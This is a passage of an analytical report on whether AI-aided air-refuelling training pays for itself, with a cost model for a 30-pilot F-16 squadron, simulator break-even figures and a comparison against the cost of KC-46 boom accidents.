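If students normally need ten flying hours, but only eight after five hours in a headset, each headset hour saves 0.4 flying hours, or 24 minutes. Simulator practice covers its running costs if the flying hours saved per simulator hour exceed the simulator's hourly cost divided by the aircraft's. At Schwier-Morales's prices, an hour in the boom simulator has to save about six minutes of tanker flying to break even. For a B-52 and a tanker at current rates, an hour in a headset costing $600 an hour would break even by saving less than half a minute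 of flying.

Ground practice is therefore worth its running costs even if it transfers only slightly to flying. That is a good reason to add it, but a weak reason to remove flights. The Air Force articles report how many flights the service cut, but they don't show that students afterwards refuelled as well as before. If an air force cuts five flights because a simulator is cheap, but the practice replaces only one, it saves money by lowering the standard of training.

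### A squadron of 30 pilots

A simple model shows when AI training would pay for itself. The squadron flies F-16Cs, and each of its 30 pilots makes four practice refuelling flights a year. Each flight takes 1.5 hours. A KC-46A spends two hours refuelling four fighters, so each pilot's share is half an hour. At the rates above, one practice flight costs

*(1.5 × $14,818) + (0.5 × $15,096) = $29,775*

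The squadron's 120 flights then cost $3.57 million a year. The next table adds AI training. The pay comes from the published rates, and the other figures are invented.

| Annual cost of AI training | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six simulator hours per pilot, at $1,500 an hour | $270,000 |
| Two more hours per pilot after one software update | $90,000 |
| Twelve hours of each pilot's time, including briefings | $41,000 |
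| Half of a major's year, as instructor | $117,000 |
| Course development, at $600,000 spread over five years | $120,000 |
| Two trips per pilot to a simulator, at $1,000 each | $60,000 |
| Total | $698,000 |

The total is about $23,000 per pilot, excluding the price of the aid itself. To recover the money, the squadron can replace some practice flights with two simulator hours each. The savings depend on whether the F-16s then stay on the ground. Squadrons often combine refuelling with other training, in which case the fighter still flies and the change saves only the tanker's share of the cost.

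| Programme | Annual cost if the F-16s stay on the ground | Annual cost if the F-16s fly anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Present programme | $3.57 million | $3.57 million |
| AI training added | $4.27 million | $4.27 million |
| AI training, one flight per pilot moved | $3.47 million | $4.13 million |
| AI training, two flights per pilot moved | $2.66 million | $4.00 million |
| No AI training, one flight per pilot moved | $2.77 million | $3.44 million |

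Whether the squadron saves money depends mainly on whether the flights it moves are still flown. If they aren't, it breaks even after moving about 26 of its 120 flights. If the F-16s fly anyway, it loses money even if it moves all 120. The tanker may also have to fly, because its boom operator needs contacts to stay current, and if both fly, the air force saves nothing on flying.

Moving one flight per pilot to the simulator leaves only a small margin. There is no saving if cancelling a flight avoids less than 88% of the full hourly rates, or if the simulator costs more than about $1,850 an hour. With two flights moved, the simulator could cost up to about $4,000 an hour before the saving disappears.

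The last row of the table matters most for the claim that AI saves money, because it shows that moving one flight per pilot to the simulator costs $0.70 million less without AI training than with it. The saving comes from the simulator, and the squadron could buy simulator time without an AI aid. A saving is attributable to AI only for flights that the squadron could not safely have moved without it.

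The squadron could also make the AI training itself cheaper by putting the AI failures into the simulator sessions where F-16 pilots already practice emergencies every month. This would avoid most of the extra simulator hours and trips, roughly halving the added cost.

### Does assistance reduce the practice pilots need?

An aid that makes refuelling easier could reduce the live practice pilots need. Developers have reason to expect this but have not published a measured saving in training. Airbus makes no claim about training in its A3R brochure. DLR cites the "significant amount of training" that manual drogue refuelling requires as one reason for its research, but does not estimate in its project description how many lessons the aids might save.

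DLR's earlier results make a saving plausible. Pilots made contact more often with the aids, so a student might reach the required success rate sooner. DLR's published trials used pilots who could already refuel, so they do not show whether beginners would learn faster. DLR could test this by training two groups of beginners, one with an aid and one without, and counting the approaches each group needs.

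The US Navy's landing aid is the strongest precedent for a saving, since the Navy cut practice substantially after introducing it. But it also accepted that new pilots would learn less of the older skill. A refuelling unit that makes the same choice might save money. A unit that wants its pilots to refuel both with and without the aid gives them more to learn, so it should budget for AI training as an added cost and not count on later savings.

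AI is already lowering the cost of developing software to refuel uncrewed aircraft, which is separate from the cost of training pilots. Tucker (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Maryland trained a program on artificial video to recognise a drogue, because gathering real images costs $45,000 per flight hour.

### Against the cost of an accident

AI training could pay for itself by preventing damage, even if it never reduces flying costs. The four KC-46 boom accidents cost an average of $8.2 million each. The squadron's AI training costs $698,000 a year, so it would break even if it prevented one such accident about every 12 years.

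Training twenty squadrons would cost $14 million a year, more than the roughly $12 million a year that the four accidents cost over the period in which they happened. None of the accidents involved an AI aid, and training could not have prevented all the damage. Preventing boom damage is therefore a doubtful reason to give every fighter squadron the full course.

According to Air Force Times (2026), the US Air Force has asked for $3.9 billion to buy 15 KC-46A tankers, or $260 million each. Preventing the loss of one tanker would pay for about 19 years of training for all 20 squadrons, even without counting the fighter or any lives saved. Nobody knows how likely such a loss is or how much AI training would reduce the risk, so an air force has no sound basis for budgeting an expected saving. It can only calculate how many accidents the training would have to prevent to cover its cost.

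If the aid is on the tanker, it is better to train boom operators first than fighter pilots. An operator may make hundreds of contacts a year with many different receivers, so training 30 operators protects far more contacts than training 30 F-16 pilots. Operators' stick movements also played a part in all four KC-46 accidents. A simulator that can reproduce a stuck nozzle would help operators whether or not their tanker gets an AI aid.
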